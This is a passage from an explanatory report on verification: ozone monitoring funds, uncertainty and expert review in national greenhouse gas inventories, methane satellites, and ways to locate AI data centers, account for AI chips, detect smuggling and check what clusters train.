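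Progress on new stations has been slow. In 2024 the parties set aside $400,000 for initial work on possible sites, and for 2026 they allowed the secretariat up to $100,000 for monitoring. In July 2026 they were still discussing pilot sites. The technical panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029, including money for regional monitoring. In Kigali, governments agreed on $695 million for all of the fund's work, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The United States and Australia had argued that the previous funding round gave countries far more than they needed.

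The ozone layer is a poor guide to whether countries comply, because its condition also depends on the weather. The Antarctic ozone hole was unusually small in 2025 and the largest in a decade in 2026. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that government scientists attributed the 2026 hole to an unusually strong ring of polar winds and said it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

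The long-term trend is still toward recovery. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) repeats the 2022 assessment's projections that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

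## Checking national greenhouse gas inventories

A government can learn how much CFC its country makes by asking a few manufacturers, but greenhouse gases come from millions of exhaust pipes, fields and gas wells, so governments have to estimate most of their emissions from statistics. The estimates are good for some gases and poor for others. Foreign reviewers mostly work from the same statistics.

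### Building an inventory

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, writes the guidelines for national inventories. These divide a country's emissions into categories, such as coal burned in power stations or methane from dairy cows. For each category, statisticians can choose from three levels of method, called tiers.

- **Tier 1** uses a default emission factor from the guidelines. For a common type of coal, this is 94.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of energy. A ton of that coal holds about 25.8 gigajoules, so burning it releases 94.6 × 25.8, or about 2,440 kilograms.
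- **Tier 2** uses factors specific to the country, such as the measured carbon content of coal from its own mines.
- **Tier 3** uses detailed models or measurements at individual plants, such as gas analyzers in chimneys.

Higher tiers cost more, so the guidelines call for them mainly in the categories that matter most to the total. The choice of tier makes little difference for gasoline, because its carbon content hardly varies, but it matters more for cows. Tier 1 applies the same default methane factor to every dairy cow in a region, so the inventory does not change if farmers switch to a feed that reduces methane. The guidelines put the uncertainty of that factor at 30 to 50 percent. Under tier 2, statisticians calculate the factor from the animals' weight, feed and milk yield, which reduces the uncertainty to about 20 percent.

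### How uncertainties combine

Frey, Penman and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the IPCC guidelines, express uncertainty as a range with a 95 percent chance of containing the true value. When statisticians multiply two figures whose errors are independent, the uncertainties combine as

total uncertainty = √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

If a country knows its coal use and emission factor to within 5 percent each, its calculated emissions are uncertain by √(5² + 5²), or about 7 percent. When it reports 100 million tons, actual emissions could be anywhere from 93 to 107 million. If it has promised to cut emissions by 2 percent a year, the first year's cut is only 2 million tons, which is smaller than the uncertainty of 7 million.

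To add categories together, statisticians convert each uncertainty to tons, square it, add the squares and take the square root. The country in this example is invented:

| Source | Emissions (million tons of CO₂ equivalent) | Uncertainty | Uncertainty in million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fuel | 400 | 7% | 28 |
| Methane | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Nitrous oxide | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 10% | 52 |

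Nitrous oxide makes up only 8 percent of the total but contributes more uncertainty than all the fuel.

These formulas cover only random errors. Frey and colleagues caution that an inventory may also have unknown biases, for example because it omits a source. An inventory's uncertainty range can therefore be narrow and still not include the true value.

### Why trends are better known than levels

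Some errors cancel when statisticians compare emissions in two years. If the emission factor for coal is 5 percent too high in both years, coal emissions come out 5 percent too high in both, and the percentage cut between them is still correct. Frey and colleagues suggest treating errors in emission factors as shared between years and errors in activity data as independent, though they note that this does not always hold.

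The table applies their method to a country that burns only coal. In the last row, most of the error in the fuel statistics is also shared between years, perhaps because the same companies underreport every year, and only 1 percent is independent.

| Errors shared between the two years | Cut after one year | Cut after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% ± 10 points | 18% ± 8 points |
| Emission factor | 2% ± 7 points | 18% ± 6 points |
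| Emission factor and most of the fuel error | 2% ± 1.4 points | 18% ± 1.2 points |

A verifier can therefore be fairly confident about cuts made over a decade, even when a single year's cut is too small to distinguish from noise. This suited the Kyoto Protocol, which for most countries compared average emissions in 2008–2012 with those of 1990.

The errors cancel only if the government uses the same method for both years. If it adopted a lower emission factor for recent years alone, it would report a cut that never happened. Under the guidelines, governments should therefore recalculate earlier years whenever they change a method.

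### Fuel, fields and forests

Fossil carbon dioxide is the easiest part of an inventory to check. Companies sell fossil fuels and governments tax them, so both keep records of the amounts. Statisticians can also calculate total fuel use in two ways. One adds up the fuel that power stations, factories and drivers report using. The other starts with production, adds imports and subtracts exports and additions to stocks, much as the Montreal Protocol does for chemicals. A large difference between the two totals points to a mistake in one of them.

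There are no such records for nitrous oxide. Bacteria in the soil make it from fertilizer, at a rate that depends on rain, temperature and soil type. The 2006 guidelines use a default of 1 percent for the share of nitrogen in fertilizer that escapes directly as nitrous oxide, but give a range of 0.3 to 3 percent, so a government that knew its fertilizer sales exactly could still be wrong about these emissions by a factor of three.

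Estimates for land can be too uncertain to show whether it absorbed or released carbon. Frey and colleagues describe an American study that combined land-use records from more than 400,000 places with data from about 3,700 soil profiles. It estimated that between 1982 and 1997 ordinary farm soils gained 10.8 million tons of carbon a year (range 6.5 to 15.3 million), while drained peaty soils lost 9.4 million tons a year (range 6.4 to 13.3 million). The net gain is 1.4 million tons a year, give or take about 5.6 million if the errors are independent, so the two kinds of soil together may have absorbed carbon or released it.

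There is also a dispute over which forest carbon to count. Governments usually take credit for all the carbon that their managed forests absorb, including growth caused by the extra carbon dioxide in the air, while many scientific models count only the direct effects of planting, logging and clearing. The totals can therefore differ even if both sides measure the forests accurately. In 2018, Giacomo Grassi and colleagues put the difference at about 4 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly a tenth of the world's emissions.

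### China's coal statistics

Fuel statistics can also be badly wrong. In 2012, Dabo Guan and colleagues compared China's national energy figures with those of its provinces. The provincial figures implied 1.4 billion tons more carbon dioxide for 2010 than the national ones, a difference about as large as Japan's emissions. The comparison could not show which set was right, because provincial officials might have exaggerated their output and counted some coal twice.

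An economic census then found gaps in the national figures, especially for small companies. In 2015, China published revised statistics that raised the figure for coal use in 2012 by 17 percent, from about 3.5 billion tons to 4.1 billion. The figure for 2005 rose by only about 5 percent, so the revision also raised the estimated growth in coal use between those years, from about 50 percent to about 70 percent.

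The same year, a team led by Zhu Liu reported an error in the opposite direction. The team analyzed 602 coal samples and data from more than 4,000 mines, and found that a ton of Chinese coal released about 40 percent less carbon dioxide than the default factor implied, partly because it contained a lot of ash. Even after allowing for the extra fuel, the team's estimate of China's 2013 emissions was 14 percent lower than those of leading international databases, so an outsider who corrected only the coal statistics would have made the estimate less accurate.

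### Reported and measured methane

For methane, researchers can compare an inventory with measurements taken near the source. In 2018, Ramón Alvarez of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and colleagues combined ground and aircraft measurements. They estimated that the American oil and gas industry emitted 13 million tons of methane in 2015, about 60 percent more than the EPA's figure of 8 million. The 5 million ton difference was equivalent to 140 million tons of carbon dioxide, or about 2 percent of the country's total emissions.

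The team thought the inventory probably missed emissions from equipment that was not working normally, such as a tank with an open hatch. Later work by Evan Sherwin and colleagues (2024) supports this. They used nearly a million aerial measurements of oil and gas sites in six American regions and found that about 3 percent of the gas produced there escaped, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2 percent of well sites caused more than half of all emissions from wells.

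Aerial surveys can also be wrong, because aircraft miss small leaks, which the team had to estimate with a model, and the six regions may not represent the whole country. But different teams using different instruments have repeatedly found more methane than the inventory reports, so random error probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Expert reviews under Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol had stricter checks than any later climate agreement. Teams of foreign experts reviewed the industrialized countries' inventories each year. They compared emission factors with those of similar countries, looked for missing sources and sometimes visited the offices that compiled the figures. They could replace a missing or faulty estimate with a cautious one, known as an adjustment. In the legal database Climate Case Chart, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* records that Kazakhstan's 2017 submission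 required adjustments for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide.

Serious problems went to a Compliance Committee, set up under rules published by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2005). One branch gave advice, and the other, the enforcement branch, could suspend a country from trading emission permits. The enforcement branch considered 12 cases involving 11 countries, according to a UNFCCC list, but not all ended in suspension.

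Greece was the first to lose its trading rights. InforMEA, a United Nations service on environmental treaties, reports that the branch ruled against Greece in April 2008 because the offices and procedures that produce its inventory, known as its national system, did not meet the guidelines. Experts then reviewed the system in Greece. The UNFCCC published their report that October, after which Greece asked for its rights back and received them in November.

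The branch later suspended other countries, including Croatia and Lithuania. It also suspended Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine from carbon trading, according to Mondaq's *Three Central And Eastern European Countries Suspended From Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading* (2011). Bulgaria lacked adequate institutions and technical skill, according to Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance Procedure of Bulgaria under the Kyoto Protocol*. Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol* describes similar failings, including missing information on forests and land use. According to Climate Case Chart, Ukraine could not account for all the changes in carbon stored on its land.

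| Country | Ruling | Trading rights restored |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 17, 2008 | November 13, 2008 |
| Croatia | November 2009 | 2012 |
| Bulgaria | June 28, 2010 | February 4, 2011 |
| Romania | August 27, 2011 | 2012 |
| Ukraine | October 12, 2011 | 2012 |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | 2012 |

Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine had a strong reason to fix their inventories. Their emissions had collapsed along with communist-era industry after 1990, which left them with surplus permits that they could sell only while they had trading rights. Reviewers could also show within months that a country's accounts were unreliable, which was enough for suspension without proof that it had emitted too much.

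Missing the emissions target itself was harder to punish. UNFCCC (2011) explains that the branch could not consider such a case until after 2012. A country had 100 days after the review of its final inventory to buy permits for any shortfall. If it still fell short, it had to make up the difference plus 30 percent in the next period, so a country that exceeded its target by 10 million tons would have to make up 13 million. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it would leave the protocol, and never faced the penalty.

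### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

The Kyoto Protocol's annual reviews covered only industrialized countries. Before 2024, China had reported national inventories for just seven years: 1994, 2005, 2010, 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2018. The Paris Agreement requires nearly all its members to file a biennial transparency report with an inventory and an account of progress toward their targets. Developing countries can use simpler methods where they lack capacity, and the poorest countries and small island states can decide when to report.

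The first biennial transparency reports were due on December 31, 2024. About 90 countries met the deadline, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) counted 101 reports by mid-April 2025, from countries with about 75 percent of global emissions. By the end of October 2026, countries had submitted 137 reports, covering about 85 percent of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

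*Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) found that all the reports missing in February 2025 were from developing countries. Many governments lack the staff to compile their inventories and, according to the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), depend on a few trained people and on foreign consultants. When a project's funding ends, the people who know how the figures were calculated may leave.

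Experts review each country's report, and other governments can then question the country about it. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, counted 140 reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 countries that had been questioned. Governments never adopted the text, and Stiell (2026) confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that they had failed to reach consensus, though for reasons that went well beyond reporting.

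The reviewers have less power than they had under Kyoto. They can recommend improvements, but they cannot replace a country's figures with their own or judge whether its target is adequate. This reflects a long dispute over foreign review, which became public at the Copenhagen conference in 2009. The Paris Agreement also has a compliance committee, which describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and cannot suspend anyone. According to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), the committee opened 208 cases in 2025 over late reports and targets, and responded with letters, reminders and consultations. By July 2026, 105 countries had met the mandatory reporting requirements and 14 had not.

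The next round is due on December 31, 2026. Nearly 40 inventories had arrived by May 20, almost all from industrialized countries, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026).

### What satellites can attribute to a plant

A satellite can give an estimate that doesn't depend on a government's statistics. It measures sunlight reflected from the ground, from which carbon dioxide and methane each absorb particular colors. Analysts can then calculate the amount of gas above each spot. If wind carries a plume away from a source, the emission rate is

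emissions per second = extra gas per square meter × width of the plume × wind speed

A methane leak can be easier to detect than a power station that emits over a hundred times as much gas by weight, because the air holds much less methane than carbon dioxide. Suppose each plume is 1 kilometer wide and the wind blows at 5 meters per second. A large coal power station that emits 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year releases 317 kilograms a second, which adds 63 grams above each square meter of ground under the plume. The air there already holds about 6,600 grams, so the increase is 1 percent. A leak of 10 tons of methane an hour adds 0.56 grams, but the air holds only about 11 grams of methane, so the increase is 5 percent.

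Scientists have still measured emissions from some large power stations. Ray Nassar and colleagues used NASA's OCO-2 and OCO-3 instruments to track changes in emissions from Bełchatów, a huge coal plant in Poland, and found that the changes broadly followed the plant's electricity output. But the instruments cover only a narrow strip or a small area at a time, and clouds block the view. Europe's CO2M satellites, planned for launch from 2027, will map carbon dioxide over much wider areas.

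National totals are harder to check, because plants and soils absorb and release more than ten times as much carbon each year as fossil fuels emit. During the pandemic in 2020, fossil emissions fell by about 5 percent, or 2 billion tons of carbon dioxide. It takes about 7.8 billion tons to raise the concentration in the air by one part per million, so the fall could lower it by at most about 0.26 parts per million. Natural changes from one year to the next can be several times larger. Scientists can separate fossil carbon from the rest by measuring carbon-14, which has long since decayed in coal and oil, but this requires air samples and costly laboratory work.

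### Methane satellites and alerts

Methane satellites differ in how much area they cover and how small a leak they can detect. Europe's TROPOMI instrument covers nearly the whole Earth every day, but each pixel is at least 5.5 kilometers across. Averaged over a pixel 7 kilometers wide, the 5 percent increase in the example shrinks to about 0.7 percent, near TROPOMI's detection limit. Satellites from GHGSat, a Canadian company, can find leaks of about 100 kilograms an hour and trace them to a single facility, but operators have to know where to point them.

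Researchers can also estimate emissions by country from TROPOMI's data, using the kind of wind model that helped trace CFC-11 to eastern China. Lu Shen and colleagues (2023) estimated that the world's oil and gas industry emitted about 30 percent more methane than governments had reported, mainly because of low reports from the United States, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan. Such estimates are less reliable where coal mines, wetlands and gas fields lie close together, because their methane mixes before the satellite measures it.

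MethaneSAT was supposed to cover the range between these two types. The Environmental Defense Fund launched the $88 million satellite in March 2024 to map areas about 200 kilometers wide in enough detail to add up many small leaks across an oil field. The group lost contact with it in June 2025 and announced that the satellite had lost power and was probably unrecoverable. Aircraft can do similar work, but only where a government allows them to fly.

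A single image is also weak evidence of a whole year's emissions. A leak of 10 tons an hour adds up to 87,600 tons if it lasts all year, but only 1,200 tons if it stops after five days. Analysts need repeated satellite passes to tell how long a leak lasted. They can ask the owner to fix it without knowing the annual total, though. Since 2023, the United Nations Environment Programme has used satellites to alert governments and companies to large leaks.

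Most of the programme's alerts have gone unanswered. In 2024, it reported responses to about 1 percent of them. By October 2025, it had sent more than 3,500 alerts about leaks in 33 countries, and the response rate had risen to 12 percent. Some of the responses led to repairs. In Algeria, an oil-field leak that had lasted since at least 1999 stopped in 2024 after the programme contacted the authorities. Better detection alone would not have stopped most of the other leaks, because the satellites had already identified the sites.

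### Less reporting from the United States

The United States did not submit its annual inventory by the April 2025 deadline. The EPA had already prepared it, and the Environmental Defense Fund obtained a copy through a public records request and published it in May. That September, the EPA proposed to end most of a program under which about 8,000 facilities report their emissions each year. Oil and gas companies would not have to report again until 2034.

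The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and is not listed in the UNFCCC's table of second reports. That month, President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the underlying climate convention, which requires the annual inventories. A withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice.

Outsiders could still estimate most American carbon dioxide emissions from fuel statistics, which the Energy Information Administration publishes for other purposes. Methane emissions would be harder to estimate. Researchers would have to rely more on aircraft and satellites, and without company reports they would have more trouble matching a plume to a particular operator or piece of equipment.

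## Finding AI data centers and accounting for chips

A large AI data center takes up to two years to build and then stays where it is, while a methane leak may last only a few days. Anyone with satellite images can find the biggest data centers. Smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings, so a verifier would also have to keep track of the chips.

### What a satellite can show

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so a site with more chips needs more cooling. According to *Methodology*, by the research institute Epoch AI, cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI usually starts from a news story or company announcement that names a town or county, then searches images of the area. After its researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison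 County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land there and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.

The researchers estimate a site's computing power from its cooling equipment:

power used by the computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and estimated from their fan sizes that each could remove about 30 megawatts (MW) of heat, for a total of 210 MW. A permit gave almost exactly the same total. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

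Permits are often the best source on what a company plans to build. American builders normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. Many other countries publish less. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound because little information is available.

Analysts can still follow some Chinese sites closely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia where builders began clearing land in October 2023. The first AI building was running by June 2025, and three were running by August 2026. The researchers could tell when a building was operating because moving fans leave colored smears in satellite images. They also looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. A verifier with the same images would have had about 20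 months' warning before the first chips began running.

It is harder to tell how much computing a site can do. Horinger's computers use about 170 MW, and Epoch AI estimates that they match the performance of 81,000 H100s. An analyst who assumed the site used H100s, at about 1 kW each, would have estimated 170,000. Huawei's chips need about twice as much power for the same work, so the analyst has to find out which chips are inside, which satellite images can't show.

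### Detection by size

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat. It can fit in a 2,000-square-meter building, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

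The last column of the table shows how long each cluster would take to reach the lowest proposed limit on training, 10^24 FLOP, if it used H100s at 40 percent utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Where else this cooling is found | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | 3 days |
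| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43 percent of American commercial buildings | 10 months |

A hundred chips, enough to break that limit within a year, fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive exterior.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold rests on a single analysis. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection starts to fail, and finding every larger site is reassuring only if there were many of them. Even if the program had found 30 out of 30, it might still miss up to one in ten elsewhere. Intelligence agencies, which have better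 images and other sources, may be able to find smaller sites.

The detection rate also leaves out false alarms. The United States has about 6 million commercial buildings. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to check about 6,000 buildings that aren't data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the whole world had only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023, though this was probably an undercount.

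Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, yet lacks the obvious outdoor cooling fans usually seen at large sites. It expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Electricity records could supplement the images. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, whereas a data center's use hardly changes. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also roughly estimate the FLOP a site performed from its energy use. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. American officials identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, equal to a thousand 10 MW clusters. A 0.1 MW cluster's demand would not stand out among that of millions of ordinary businesses. The verifier would also need the local power company's help, which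 a suspected state might forbid.

Builders, technicians and neighbors may also know about a site that satellites have missed, and some may be willing to report it. But a small site employs few people, so there are fewer potential informants.

All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the data center. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They stress that researchers have studied this question very little.

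### Unknown owners and unknown locations

A verifier can also start from the number of chips sold and try to account for each one. Epoch AI estimates sales from chip companies' accounts and analysts' reports, then assigns the chips to owners. In the version Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese companies it did not name individually, and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unidentified buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

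A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 percent of the chips. That figure probably dates from late 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents. By November 6, 2026, Epoch AI had added dozens of sites, including some outside the United States, and estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 percent. The database still omits most sites that opened before 2024 and can miss those under 100 MW, so many of the unlocated chips are probably in ordinary data centers that haven't been added yet.

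The difference matters for estimating the largest possible hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten take the million chips without a known owner as a rough upper bound. This makes sense if the violator is an unknown buyer. But in an agreement between states, the violator might be a government that directs its own well-known companies, and knowing that a company owns a chip does not stop it from using the chip at a secret site. The bound then has to include every chip whose location is unknown:

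| Chips that might be hidden | Number |
|---|---|
| Those with no identifiable owner | About 1 million |
| Those not traced to a particular company | 4.5 million |
| Those with no known location, if 45 percent are located | 11 million |
| Those with no known location, if 15 percent are located | 17 million |

These numbers are worldwide, so the bound for any one country would be lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Physical limits reduce the bound further. A million H100s would draw about 1,000 MW, a hundred times the power at which satellites seem to detect data centers well, so a single hidden site of that size is very unlikely. It would be easier to spread the missing chips among many small sites.

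When the owner is known, the verifier can at least question them. An agreement could require companies to declare where their chips are, and inspectors could then count the chips. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft treaty, propose that governments start with such declarations and search for undeclared chips using intelligence, power records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

Even a complete list of owners and locations would not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, so it counts those chips under owners such as Microsoft and Amazon. The user may also be in another country, since many clusters can be used remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes.

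### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have moved large numbers there anyway, which gives some idea of how well governments can track chips today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the combined performance of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

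Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then had to guess how much smuggling never comes to light:

total smuggled = known cases / share of smuggling that is discovered

The total would be 375,000 chips if investigators discover 80 percent of them, 1.2 million if they discover 25 percent, and 3 million if they discover 10 percent. Epoch AI lowered its central estimate to about 530,000 because some accusations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

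The second method is based on sellers in China, who can legally resell the chips and advertise openly. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the amount each might sell and got about 700,000. The two methods' results are close, but their ranges are so wide that the agreement only modestly supports them.

The best-documented cases are large. American prosecutors have charged people at Supermicro, a server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks of its sites found about 86,000. The location of about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips is therefore unconfirmed. The gap alone does not prove that they went to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, says that Megaspeed's complicated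 ownership may include ties to China.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. As with coolants, differences in timing or classification could explain part of the gap. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smuggling also makes the ownership count less reliable. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its total for China, so it may still count them under the company that first bought them or in the unidentified group.

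This record is not a direct test of a treaty, because China never agreed to the American restrictions and has no duty to enforce them. If China joined a treaty, its police and customs officers could look for illegal chips and would probably find more than foreign journalists have. But if the Chinese government itself wanted to cheat, foreigners would again have to rely on leaks and trade records.

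### Checking where a chip is

Governments have tried to track chips more closely. According to Fortune (2025), the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or ship them through its ports. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Washington research group Center for a New American Security, proposed adding a notification requirement for AI chips to American export rules.

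Such rules cover a chip's journey but not what happens afterward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to keep track of chips after that. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. These inspections could start at once, but only if governments let the inspectors in. Alternatively, a chip could confirm its location over the internet, without a visit.

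In the second method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time / 2

A server can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometers away, dividing by 2 because the signal travels both ways. The nearest point of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometers, since a slow connection can delay the reply from a nearby chip. The server also gets no reply from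 a chip that has broken down or that its owner has switched off, so a missing reply is a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation.

The result is only as trustworthy as the secret key. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method. The method would also miss older chips unless their owners added the equipment it needs.

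American lawmakers have proposed such checks mainly to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be equipped with a way to verify their location before they are exported. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring the idea. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

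China has been suspicious of these plans. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked whether the chips it sold in China contained features for tracking them or shutting them down. Nvidia said they did not. A check that an American company controls may help enforce American law, but in a treaty both sides would need to be sure that it reported only what they had agreed to.

If the parties did agree, they could register each new chip when it left the factory, much as START did with missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the verifiers would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock kept growing at that rate, a million unregistered chips would go from 5 percent of the total to less than 1 percent in two years. But they could still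 train the same models, and better algorithms would make them more useful each year.

### Training across several sites

Searching for large buildings works best if large training runs need them. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange their results after every small step. Long distances slow the exchange, so developers have usually put the chips close together.

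The largest companies can link their sites with fast private cables. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and in November 2025 Microsoft described a network joining AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Each of these sites is large enough to find, but an analyst who looked at only one would underestimate the computing power available for a single training run.

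Other groups have trained models over the ordinary internet. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the group combines the changes, so the sites exchange far less data. The compute of such a run is roughly

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. By March 2026 a project called Templar had trained one with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12), or about 5 × 10^23.

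The Templar run used far less compute than leading companies use, but it was eight times larger than the Prime Intellect run and reached about half the MIRI draft's limit. Under that draft, the run would have needed approval and monitoring. The two runs show that training at this scale no longer needs a single large site, but not that it could be kept secret, since both groups announced their work.

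Scher and Thiergart expect that a large training run could be split across several clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips each, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. The MIRI draft's rule on clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents would depend almost entirely on declarations, chip registries and informants, because satellites could do little to help enforce it.

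## Checking what a data center trained and where the model went

A data center that trains a forbidden model looks the same from above as one that runs a model to answer customers' questions. Inspectors who have found the building and counted its chips still have to learn what the chips compute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask whether the chips at a known site did the work the owner declared and whether they did anything else.

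Inspectors need both answers. An owner could declare a weather simulation that never ran and spend the time on forbidden training, or could honestly declare one training run and leave out another. To rule this out, inspectors would keep accounts:

unexplained computing = everything the chips could have done − declared work that inspectors have confirmed

A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm how the owner used 6.9 million of them, the other 300,000 could have performed about 4 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. That is less than half the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the unexplained chip-hours from three such months would together exceed it. Small gaps matter less under a higher limit. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

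### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it could show | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code, data and model the chip ran | Chips that nobody can secretly tamper with | Early versions on sale, probably too easy to hack |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchanged, or what entered and left the site | Devices that both sides trust | Mostly designs |
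| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the chips' activity fits the declared work | Physical access, and a separate check that the declared work is real | Tests on single chips |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that employees know about | Legal protection and private contact with inspectors | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Access to employees and an agreed list of questions | Could start soon |
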